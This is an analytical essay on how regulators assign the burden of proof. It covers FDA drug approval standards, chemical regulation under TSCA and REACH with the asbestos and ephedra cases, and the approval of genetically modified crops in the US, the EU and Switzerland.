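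In *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell found that Britain got many drugs earlier than the United States, and that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The phrase "drug lag" comes from this debate. Wardell's most striking example was practolol, a heart drug that might have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But British doctors found in the mid-1970s that practolol damaged patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs without that defect later saved many heart patients. The delay probably led to deaths, but approving practolol, the drug that made the delay famous, would have been a mistake.

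Congress addressed the lag in 1992 by charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the FDA agreed to review deadlines in return. Reviews sped up, and *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2012) found that the FDA was faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access under the fee system saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew was 56,000 years of life lost. These findings are good evidence for hiring more reviewers but little evidence about the burden of proof, since the fees left the evidence requirement in place.

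### How much error a trial should allow

Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work, whether the disease is a mild rash or pancreatic cancer. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the threshold that would minimize total expected harm for each disease. They counted the harm from approving ineffective drugs and from rejecting effective ones, using national data on the death and disability each disease causes.

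The method applies the break-even formula to a trial result. Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and a trial is large enough to detect a working drug 90% of the time at the usual 2.5% threshold. If approving a useless drug is as bad as rejecting a working one, the best threshold is about 5%. It rises to about 18% if rejecting a working drug is ten times worse, and falls to about 1% if approving a useless one is ten times worse.

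Isakov and colleagues also found that the best threshold varied widely between diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer, which many men survive for decades, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

The larger figures depend heavily on how often untested drugs work. In the illustration above, if one drug in ten works instead of one in two, the 18% threshold for the deadly disease drops below 6%. Cancer drugs fail more often than most, so one in ten is the more realistic rate. A lenient threshold also makes later evidence harder to collect, because patients who can get a drug from a pharmacy have little reason to join a trial in which they may receive a placebo. The case for a standard that varies with the disease is strong, but I trust the direction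 of these results more than their size.

### Routes around full proof

Patients with fatal diseases had already made the same argument without the mathematics. In 1992, after years of protest by people with AIDS and their supporters, the FDA created accelerated approval. A company can obtain it by showing that a drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size or viral load that is "reasonably likely" to predict longer or better life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real.

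Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little reason to finish testing it quickly. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and about a third of those were past their planned completion dates. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit in only 20 of them, though the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval.

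Withdrawing a drug can take years. Doctors could still prescribe Makena, a hormone injection intended to prevent premature birth, for four years after its confirmatory trial found no benefit. The FDA had granted the drug accelerated approval in 2011. The trial failed in 2019, the agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, and the company fought the decision until 2023.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, required companies to report progress every six months, and simplified withdrawal. The reform gives companies a stronger incentive to start trials while the FDA can still withhold approval. It doesn't cover regular approvals based on surrogate endpoints. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most adult cancer approvals over two decades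 were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses on surrogate evidence.

Off-label prescribing is a much wider gap. The FDA regulates what companies sell and claim, not how doctors practise, so a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for any condition. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were off-label and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Companies may not promote off-label uses, and in 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion to settle a case largely about such promotion. Some off-label uses are standard care, especially for children and cancer patients. Others go wrong. In the 1990s, doctors prescribed the diet drugs fenfluramine and phentermine together, and some patients developed damaged heart valves.

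Pharmacists can also mix drugs for individual patients without FDA approval, a practice called compounding. In 2012 contaminated steroid injections from a Massachusetts compounder that was mass-producing drugs gave more than 750 people meningitis and other infections, and over 60 died. Congress tightened the rules the following year. But compounders may still copy a drug that is in short supply, and they sold large quantities of weight-loss injections under that exception until the FDA declared the shortages over in 2024 and 2025.

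### One trial or two

For most of the period since 1962, the FDA read "substantial evidence" to mean two successful pivotal trials, the main trials supporting an approval. In 1997 Congress also allowed approval based on one such trial plus confirmatory evidence from elsewhere, and this gradually became common. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one.

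In February 2026 Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the FDA would normally require one trial with confirmatory evidence, an attempt to make existing practice official. Martin Makary was then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million and argued that modern biology gives other ways to tell whether a drug works. They noted that a second trial cuts the chance of a false positive for an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but thought the comparison mattered less now that companies seldom test inert substances.

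How much it matters depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose companies test 10,000 drugs, each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, and nobody gets a second attempt.

| Drugs that work | Trials required | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One | 225 | 900 | 20% |
| 1,000 | Two | 6 | 810 | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | One | 125 | 4,500 | 2.7% |
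| 5,000 | Two | 3 | 4,050 | 0.1% |

Prasad and Makary have a reasonable case for dropping the second trial if half the drugs tested work, because that trial would keep out about 450 effective drugs along with about 120 ineffective ones. If only a tenth work, a fifth of the drugs approved on one trial alone would be ineffective, and the confirmatory evidence would have to screen them out.

Biological reasoning can't always replace trial evidence. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers ran a placebo-controlled trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. Prasad and Makary do say that the FDA may still ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism is vague or its benefit rests on a surrogate. Their main example, the leukaemia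 drug imatinib, had an unusually large effect. It won approval in 2001 on blood counts alone, and national death rates later confirmed its benefit.

Former FDA officials also objected to how the single-trial policy was made and announced, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Makary resigned on 12 May, and Prasad left too. Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, warned that the agency might return to expecting two trials, because Makary had announced many policies in articles, press releases and podcasts without formal rulemaking. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told a member of Congress that two articles by Makary and Prasad were not agency policy, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The article on single trials was not one of the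 two.

By then the FDA had put the idea into a formal draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), published in June. Under the draft, a company relying on one trial generally needs either strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a related disease, or a trial that is highly persuasive by itself. The agency may demand a stricter threshold than 2.5% where there was little earlier reason to expect the drug to work, and may accept a looser one in some circumstances. This is closer to Isakov and colleagues' approach than a flat rule of one trial or two would be.

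The draft guidance is not binding and does not change the statute. Still, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The company would still have to prove that its drug works.

Reviewers will have to make more of these judgements with fewer colleagues. In November, the FDA was still recovering from its mass loss of staff in 2025 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Diamantas resigned effective 4 December, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper 2026) reported that Sara Brenner would take over, the third person to lead the agency in 2026.

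### Why the regime has lasted

Since 1962 Congress and the FDA have repeatedly relaxed the standard of proof for drugs, but they have never moved the burden back to the public. One reason is that companies gain from meeting it. The requirement keeps out rivals who can't afford trials, and a 1984 law gives the maker of a newly approved compound at least five years of protection from generic copies and restores some of the patent time lost to testing. Large drug companies therefore complain far more about delays and costs than about the burden of proof itself.

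Exceptions to the requirement for full proof have also reduced the pressure to drop it. People dying of a disease with no treatment have the strongest argument against the requirement, and since 1992 the FDA has been able to give them drugs earlier without abandoning it. Patients also failed to win access through the courts. In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to exempt terminally ill patients who wanted laetrile, an unproven cancer remedy made from apricot kernels, and in 2007 a federal appeals court found no constitutional right to experimental drugs.

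Public opinion favours caution because the harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a useful one. Everyone could see the children harmed by thalidomide, but a patient who dies because a drug is still in trials is seldom recorded as a victim of regulation. This helps the approval system survive whether or not its standard is right, so its long life is weak evidence that it strikes the right balance.

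The user fees are the only part of the system that expires. Congress has to renew them every five years, and the current agreement runs out in September 2027. If it lapsed, companies would still need approval but the FDA would have fewer people to review their applications, so the industry has a strong reason to lobby for renewal.

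## Use until harm is shown: chemicals and dietary supplements

Congress chose the opposite default for most other chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could sell an industrial chemical until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that it posed an unreasonable risk. A 1994 law treated dietary supplements much the same way. The cases of asbestos and the herbal stimulant ephedra show that regulators can take a long time to prove such a risk, even for products that kill people.

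### Evidence first, tests later

When the EPA began reviewing chemicals in 1979, American companies were already selling about 62,000 of them. Congress let them all stay on sale, whether or not anyone had tested them. The EPA could order a company to test one, but *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains why it seldom did. The agency first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment had substantial exposure. It also had to find that existing data were inadequate and testing was necessary. In practice, the EPA needed evidence of toxicity or exposure before it could require the studies that would provide it.

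Each testing rule took between 2 and 10 years. By 2005 the EPA had required tests on 185 chemicals and had internally reviewed about 2% of the grandfathered chemicals. In 1998 it looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported at more than a million pounds a year. Only 7% had results for all six basic measures of toxicity and environmental behaviour, and 43% had none. The agency knew even less about chemicals made in smaller amounts.

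Officials tried to avoid the problem by negotiating voluntary tests, but in 1984 a federal court ruled that these agreements could not replace the rules Congress had prescribed. Later schemes were more successful. From 1998, companies volunteered basic data on most high-volume chemicals, though no company sponsored about 300 of them.

Companies had to tell the EPA if they learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but they had no duty to look for risks. This gave them an incentive not to test, which can arise under any system that allows use until harm is shown.

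New chemicals got more scrutiny than existing ones. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before production and submit whatever data it had, but only about 15% of notices included any health or safety tests. The agency filled the gap by comparing each molecule with similar ones that had been tested. In one industry check on polymers, the EPA's models predicted toxicity to trout very accurately but were wrong about a quarter of the time on the growth of algae. If the agency did not act in time, production could begin. By 2005 its reviews had led to withdrawals, controls or further notice requirements for over 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, while it had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Grandfathering therefore favoured old products over new ones, even when the new ones might have been safer.

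### The asbestos ban that failed

Asbestos was probably the strongest case the EPA would ever have for a ban. Doctors had known for decades that the fibres cause lung disease and cancer. The agency began work on a rule in 1979, its advisers reviewed more than 100 studies, and in July 1989 it issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to prevent 202 deaths by the year 2000, or 148 if later deaths were discounted (given less weight). The expected cost was $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

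Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but found that the EPA had not justified banning it. Congress had told the agency to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, but the EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. The judges held that it should have started with the mildest measures, such as warning labels, and calculated the costs and benefits of each step until it reached an adequate one.

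The judges also faulted the EPA for refusing to assess what would replace asbestos. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefit, and they were tempted to uphold that part of the rule. But engineers the EPA had commissioned could not say whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes, and worse brakes could have killed more people than the ban saved.

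Some individual bans looked very expensive. The ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The figures were this high partly because the EPA had counted only lives saved up to 2000 and left the rest unquantified, although asbestos cancers usually appear decades after exposure. The judges refused to let the EPA use the uncounted lives to justify bans regardless of cost. The EPA had also revised its exposure estimates after the hearings closed, which raised the expected benefit by more than a third, without giving anyone a chance to comment.

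The judges were right to worry about brakes, but their reasoning on pipes is weaker. They compared the few lives that the pipe ban would save with an estimate of up to 20 cancer deaths a year from plants making PVC, the likely substitute. But that estimate covered the whole PVC industry, most of which would have existed even without the ban.

The court required the EPA to support its rule with "substantial evidence", a phrase Congress also uses in drug law. Gaps in the evidence kept asbestos on sale, whereas they would keep a new drug off the market. The ban survived only for new uses and for products that were already off the market by July 1989.

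The agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the original Act, according to the legal scholar Rothschild (2024). American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred by 2020. Lawsuits by injured workers, which bankrupted dozens of manufacturers, caused much of the decline. But the lawsuits came after most of the exposure, and about 2,500 Americans a year still die of mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos.

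### The 2016 reform and the second ban

In 2016 Congress rewrote the Act, with support from a chemical industry tired of differing state laws. It deleted the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to judge risk without considering cost. It also set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and let the agency demand tests simply by issuing an order.

Congress now requires the EPA to reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts, a change like the one it made for drugs in 1962. A company can no longer go ahead just because the agency hasn't objected. Reviews often run well past the 90-day limit, as ArentFox Schiff's *No Ban, No Problem* notes, and the company must now wait for them to finish. For existing chemicals, the burden of proof stayed with the EPA.

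Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals the EPA chose to evaluate. The agency planned to leave out asbestos already installed in buildings, but a court ruled in 2019 that it had to assess those uses too (EPA 2021). In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. These uses included gaskets, replacement brakes and diaphragms for making chlorine, with phase-out periods ranging from months to years. In 2025 the agency began to reconsider the rule, then dropped the effort.

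On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the EPA's second asbestos ban. The same court had overturned the first. Industry groups had argued that the rule went too far, and a union and public health groups that it did not go far enough. The court found that none of them had properly shown that the rule injured its members, a point the EPA had not initially raised. The company with the clearest claim, the chlorine producer Olin, had withdrawn in May, according to Gelman's *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026). The ban is therefore in force 47 years after the EPA began work on the first one, but no court has ruled on whether the evidence supports it. It does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

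It might not have survived a ruling on the evidence. On 15 September 2026 the same court struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a paint-stripping solvent whose fumes killed at least 85 Americans between 1980 and 2018. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the EPA concluded in 2020 that 47 of the solvent's 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk. The rule banned 40 of them, but the agency based it on a single risk finding for the whole chemical. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the judges wanted proof of unreasonable risk for each use and rejected the agency's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment.

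Bergeson, Engler and Schmit (2026) stress in *The East Fork Decision* that the Act's "substantial evidence" test is stricter than the one courts apply to most federal rules. Congress removed one obstacle in 2016 but kept that test. The EPA is also reconsidering its rules on two other solvents, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Paused Chemical Lawsuits Offer Path to Regulatory Overhaul*.

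Old processes have also kept some of their protection. In December 2023 the EPA used its power over significant new uses of chemicals to order the company Inhance to stop treating plastic containers in a way that created PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals. Inhance had been using the process for decades, and the Fifth Circuit cancelled the orders because, as E&E News reported, it thought that calling the process "new" defied common sense.

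### "No data, no market"

The European Union went further than the United States by ending grandfathering. Its old rules had also required tests on new chemicals while exempting about 100,000 existing ones. Since 2007 a regulation called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) has required every company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with safety data. An article titled "No data, no market" bars the sale of unregistered substances. Companies must submit more data for larger volumes, and existing chemicals had to comply in three stages, in 2010, 2013 and 2018.

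By the last deadline, 13,620 companies had registered 21,551 substances. The European Chemicals Agency had prepared for up to 60,000 registrations in the final phase and received about 33,000. Some companies probably dropped low-volume products instead of paying for data, though the forecast may simply have been too high.

Registration is much weaker than approval. The agency has three weeks to check that a file is complete, and the company may then sell the substance even though no one has judged whether the data are sound. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the files it examined on high-volume chemicals failed to meet at least one data requirement. Companies can skip a test by arguing that it is unnecessary or by using results from a similar substance, and they often gave little justification for doing so. The agency's own checks also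 found many gaps. The Commission has since raised the share of files that the agency must check from 5% to 20%, but a company with a deficient file can generally keep selling the substance while correcting the file.

REACH requires companies to produce evidence about their chemicals, but it does not fully shift the burden of persuasion to them. To ban a use, European authorities usually have to show an unacceptable risk. The exception is a few dozen highly hazardous substances, which companies may use only with permission. This is still a large improvement on the American position, because a regulator who suspects a chemical is harmful can usually start with the file companies submitted to register it.

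The European Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH. It has considered making registrations expire after ten years and allowing regulators to cancel those with inadequate data, so that a company could lose the right to sell its chemical. The Commission missed its original target of 2022 for the proposal. Its internal review board rejected the supporting analysis in September 2025, and the Commission missed its next target, the end of that year.

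### Ephedra

Supplement makers and their customers campaigned hard in the early 1990s against FDA plans for tighter control. Congress sided with them in the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of October 1994, which put the burden of proof on the government. By then the FDA was already receiving reports of illness from ephedra, a Chinese herb that companies sold for weight loss and energy. Its active ingredients, chiefly ephedrine, raise blood pressure and heart rate.

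In early 1995 the FDA warned the public about one ephedra product after more than 100 reports of harm. In March 1996 a 20-year-old student, Peter Schlendorf, died in Florida after taking another ephedra product, which its makers sold as a legal high. In June 1997, after receiving about 800 reports, the FDA proposed to limit doses, restrict use to seven days and ban combinations with caffeine.

Companies objected that the reports did not prove anything, and in 1999 the GAO partly agreed. It said the number of reports justified concern but found that the FDA had based its proposed dose limit on only 13 of them. The FDA withdrew the limit in 2000. Later that year, two California doctors published a review of 140 reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They judged that ephedra had definitely or probably caused 31% of the cases and possibly caused another 31%. Ten people in these two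 groups had died.

The best evidence of harm was in the files of Metabolife, the largest seller of ephedra supplements. The company had told the FDA that it knew of no serious illnesses among its customers. In 2002, under pressure from investigators, it handed over records of more than 13,000 complaints, some of them about heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The law did not require supplement makers to report such complaints. Metabolife's founder later pleaded guilty to lying to the FDA.

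In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. A few weeks later the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a government-commissioned review of the supplement. In the trials it covered, ephedra users lost about 0.9 kilograms a month more than people on a placebo, and had two to three times the odds of palpitations, psychiatric symptoms and stomach upsets. No trial had recorded a death or heart attack, but the trials combined were too small to detect a serious harm affecting fewer than about one user in 1,000.

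The FDA's ban on ephedra supplements took effect on 12 April 2004, by which time the agency had reports of 155 deaths. Many of those people may have died of other causes, but the FDA's legal argument did not depend on the exact number. The agency argued that a risk is unreasonable when it outweighs the benefit, and that a small, temporary weight loss could not outweigh even a low risk of stroke. This applies the break-even rule to a very small benefit. A judge in Utah rejected the ban for low doses in 2005 because the agency had no proof of harm at those doses, but an appeals court restored it in 2006.

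Ephedra's harms were relatively easy to notice because they appeared within hours or weeks and some of the victims were young and healthy. Even so, the FDA took about seven years after proposing limits on ephedra to ban it. In 2006 Congress required supplement makers to report serious illnesses to the FDA, which closed the gap that Metabolife had exploited but left the burden of proof unchanged.

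Grandfathering also remains a problem, because no official list shows which ingredients were on sale before October 1994. A company that treats its ingredient as old sends the FDA no safety notice, and the agency has to prove that the ingredient is new. The FDA estimated that the number of supplements grew from about 4,000 in 1994 to 55,600 in 2012, yet by 2016 it had received fewer than 1,000 safety notices for new ingredients.

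### Untested substitutes

When regulators ban one product under a permit-until-harm regime, companies can replace it with another. After the ephedra ban, some companies turned to DMAA, a stimulant that a drug company had once sold as a nasal decongestant. The FDA sent warning letters in 2012, after reports of deaths, and one maker, USPlabs, replaced the DMAA in its weight-loss product with aegeline, a compound from an Asian fruit tree. In 2013 doctors in Hawaii noticed a cluster of liver failures among the product's users. Investigators counted 97 cases of hepatitis across the country, with three liver transplants and one death.

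Eight companies agreed in 2006 to phase out PFOA, a PFAS compound used to make non-stick coatings. DuPont replaced it with GenX, which the EPA allowed in 2009 on condition that the company captured nearly all its emissions from the new production. In 2017 residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. The plant upstream had been releasing it since about 1980 as a by-product of an older process that the EPA's order did not cover. In 2021 the EPA set a safe daily dose for GenX that was lower than the one it was then using for PFOA.

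In 1991 the Fifth Circuit addressed the danger that substitutes for a banned product may also be toxic. It required the EPA to consider their toxicity whenever an opponent of the ban produced credible evidence of it. This rule protects the old product whenever nobody has properly studied the new one. A legislature could instead require the seller of the substitute to prove it safe, so that missing data would keep the substitute off the market without helping the hazardous product stay on it.

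### The case for letting products in first

Defenders of these regimes point to the low cost of bringing a new chemical to market. A toxicity test can take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is too much for a chemical with a small market. Companies dropped over 1,600 new chemicals after notifying the EPA, sometimes because the agency had asked for tests, and some of those chemicals were presumably safe. Under the old European rules, which required tests starting at volumes of a tenth of a tonne or even less, companies notified only about 2,700 new chemicals between 1981 and 2001, while American companies brought about 20,000 to market between 1979 and 2005. Europe did not count polymers, so the true gap is smaller, but polymers probably don't account for all of it.

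The other part of the defence is that few products turn out to be harmful. For supplements, this has some support from a 2015 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which estimated that they send about 23,000 Americans to emergency departments each year. About half of American adults take supplements, so this is roughly one visit a year for every 5,000 users. Most supplements are vitamins, minerals and familiar herbs, and requiring a drug-style trial for each would cost far more than it saved. The danger is concentrated in stimulants, weight-loss products and a few other categories, for which a requirement to show safety first would be much easier to justify.

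Emergency visits miss slow harms such as cancer, and asbestos showed how many people a slow-acting product can kill before anyone acts.

The claim is nearly untestable for industrial chemicals. By 2005 the government had restricted only five existing substances or groups, but it had hardly examined the others. After the 2016 reform required it to evaluate existing chemicals, the EPA found that each of the first ten it evaluated posed an unreasonable risk in at least one use. It had picked those ten because it already suspected them, so the results are weak evidence about the tens of thousands it did not pick. Testing a random sample of the grandfathered chemicals would give an estimate of how many are harmful, but neither the original Act nor the 2016 reform requires it.

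## The same crops under both rules: genetically modified plants

Drugs and industrial chemicals are so different that the products themselves may explain part of the difference in how their rules have worked. Genetically modified crops allow a closer comparison, because companies have offered the same seeds to governments with very different rules. One example is MON 810, a maize to which Monsanto added a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), which makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars. American regulators finished reviewing MON 810 in 1996, and modified varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's maize fields. The European Union approved it in 1998, and it is still the only modified crop that farmers there may grow.

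### The American rules

In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Officials had decided that existing laws were enough for modified organisms, and that existing agencies could apply them to each product, whatever method had created it. The Department of Agriculture considers whether a modified plant could act as a plant pest, the EPA regulates any pesticide the plant makes, and the FDA is responsible for food.

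The default rule depends on the agency. The Department of Agriculture and the EPA both require approval. A company needs the department's permission for field trials and must petition it before planting without restrictions. It also needs an EPA registration to sell a plant that makes its own insecticide.

Food safety regulation works more like the system for dietary supplements. The FDA reasoned in its 1992 policy that all food contains DNA, and that the proteins, fats and carbohydrates in modified plants would mostly resemble those people already eat. It therefore presumed these foods were safe and required approval only if a plant contained a substance substantially different from those already in food, which the company judges first.

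The FDA invited companies to consult it before selling a new crop. A company that does so sends a summary of its data comparing the crop's nutrients, toxins and possible allergens with those of ordinary varieties. If the reviewers are satisfied, the agency replies that it has no further questions and reminds the company that it remains legally responsible for the food. In 2001 the FDA proposed to require 120 days' notice, but it never completed the rule. Companies have consulted the agency anyway, probably because food manufacturers would hesitate to buy a crop that it had not reviewed.

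The Department of Agriculture's control also had a gap, because it depended on the law on plant pests. Most early modified plants contained DNA from a bacterium or virus that infects plants, so that law covered them. In 2011 the department concluded that it had no power to regulate a herbicide-tolerant grass from the lawn-care company Scotts, because the grass contained no such DNA.

### StarLink

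StarLink was a Bt maize whose insecticidal protein broke down more slowly in heat and in simulated digestion than other Bt proteins. Many food allergens also break down slowly under these conditions. The company could not rule out allergic reactions, so in 1998 the EPA registered the maize only for animal feed and industrial use.

In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Food companies recalled some 300 products, and Aventis, which by then owned StarLink, gave up the registration within weeks. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of American maize land, but its pollen had drifted into neighbouring fields and grain merchants had mixed it with other maize. Aventis and its partners later paid farmers $110 million to settle claims over lost sales.

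The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated 28 people who seemed to have had allergic reactions. Seventeen gave usable blood samples, and none had antibodies to the StarLink protein. The EPA's scientific advisers doubted that the test was sensitive enough to settle the question. The EPA had put the burden of proof on the company and enforced it, but it had also relied on keeping two identical-looking kinds of grain apart from the field to the factory. It has since refused to approve a crop for feed unless people can safely eat it too.

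### A European application, step by step

A company that wants to sell a modified crop in the European Union first sends an application to a national authority, which passes it to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The application must show where the new DNA sits in the plant's genome and compare the plant with a conventional relative. It must also cover toxicity and allergies, normally with a 90-day feeding study in rats, and include a method for detecting the crop in food. An application to grow the crop must also cover its effects on wildlife and other farms.

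EFSA aims to give its opinion within six months, but the countdown pauses whenever it asks for more data, so the opinion often takes years. The European Commission then has three months to propose a decision, and representatives of the national governments vote on it. Approving or rejecting the proposal requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither side has one, the proposal goes to an appeal committee with the same threshold. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission may decide alone.

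Since this system began in 2004, governments have hardly ever reached a qualified majority for or against a modified crop. The Commission usually approves crops for import after the deadlock, and European livestock eat large amounts of modified soya from the Americas. Applications to plant modified crops in Europe, however, stall at the last step. An application to grow a Bt maize called 1507 dates from 2001, and EFSA first gave it a favourable opinion in 2005. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The following February, 19 of the then 28 governments voted against the maize but did not have enough votes to reject it. The Commission was free to approve the maize but never did.

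Since 1998 the Commission has approved only one modified crop for planting, a starch potato called Amflora, which it approved in 2010. Its maker, BASF, abandoned it in 2012, and a court annulled the approval on procedural grounds in 2013.

The deadlock also keeps MON 810 on the market, because Monsanto applied to renew the approval in 2007 and the old approval stays valid until the Commission decides. EFSA judged that the applicants in these cases had met their burden of proof, but the governments' votes do not depend on EFSA's opinion, so better evidence alone will not get a crop approved for cultivation in the EU.

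### The unofficial moratorium

The EU approved no new genetically modified products for more than five years after October 1998, although no law had imposed a halt. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block approvals, declared that they would do so until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. Companies kept submitting applications during the halt, and scientists kept reviewing them.

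The new labelling and tracing rules took full effect in April 2004. In May the Commission lifted the moratorium by approving imports of a modified sweetcorn, after the governments had again failed to agree. The condition that the five governments had set was about giving consumers information, and meeting it required no new evidence of safety.

The United States, Canada and Argentina had by then complained to the World Trade Organization. In September 2006 its panel ruled that the EU had operated a moratorium and caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures, including those for 24 of the 27 individual applications in dispute. The panel also ruled against six countries that had banned crops the EU had already approved. Those countries had relied on the clause that allows provisional restrictions when scientific evidence is insufficient, but the panel found that EU scientists had had enough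 evidence to assess the risks and that the bans were not based on such an assessment.

The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe or whether the EU may require approval before sale. Under trade law, a government can therefore keep the burden of proof on the company if it finishes its reviews without undue delay. The ruling changed little in European fields, because the EU had already resumed approving imports and several national bans stayed in place.

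### National opt-outs

In 2015 the EU allowed its members to refuse modified crops on their own territory even if the EU had approved them. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to leave its territory out. After approval, it can restrict planting for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, provided these do not conflict with EFSA's assessment of the risks. Governments no longer had to present an objection to modified farming as a scientific finding.

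By October 2015, 17 countries, along with Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, had opted out of growing MON 810 or crops awaiting approval. The companies did not contest the requests. Supporters of the change had hoped that governments would stop blocking crops elsewhere once they could refuse them at home, but the votes remained deadlocked, and the EU has approved no new genetically modified crop for planting since.

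### Switzerland's five renewals

Switzerland, which is not an EU member, already had an approval system when it added a moratorium. In November 2005 voters passed an initiative that barred the authorities from approving modified crops and farm animals for five years. Research, including field trials, was exempt so that scientists could study the risks before the moratorium ended. Importers can still bring in approved modified food and feed.

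| Year of decision | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | November 2010 | Voters wanted farming free of modified crops |
| 2010 | November 2013 | Time to finish a national research programme |
| 2013 | 2017 | Public opposition and the reputation of Swiss produce |
| 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| 2022 | December 2025 | Open questions about gene editing |
| 2025 | December 2030 | Time to write a law on edited plants |

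A government-commissioned research programme on the benefits and risks of modified plants, which ran from 2007 to 2011, found no special risk to the environment. Parliament still extended the moratorium in 2013, according to the *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* from the Bundesrat, the Swiss federal government. In 2016 the government proposed zones for growing modified crops and rules to keep them separate from other crops. Parliament rejected the plan by a clear margin in 2017 and extended the moratorium again. Its members were protecting a selling point, and the findings on environmental risk were irrelevant to that.

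When Parliament extended the moratorium to 2025, it also told the government to draft a risk-based approval system for some plants from new breeding methods by mid-2024. The government missed that deadline, partly because it wanted to see what the EU would do. *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), a report by the parliamentary committee Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, therefore proposed extending the moratorium by two more years. According to the report, the moratorium had so far had no visible effect on the economy, and the United States and Canada had called the previous extension protectionist.

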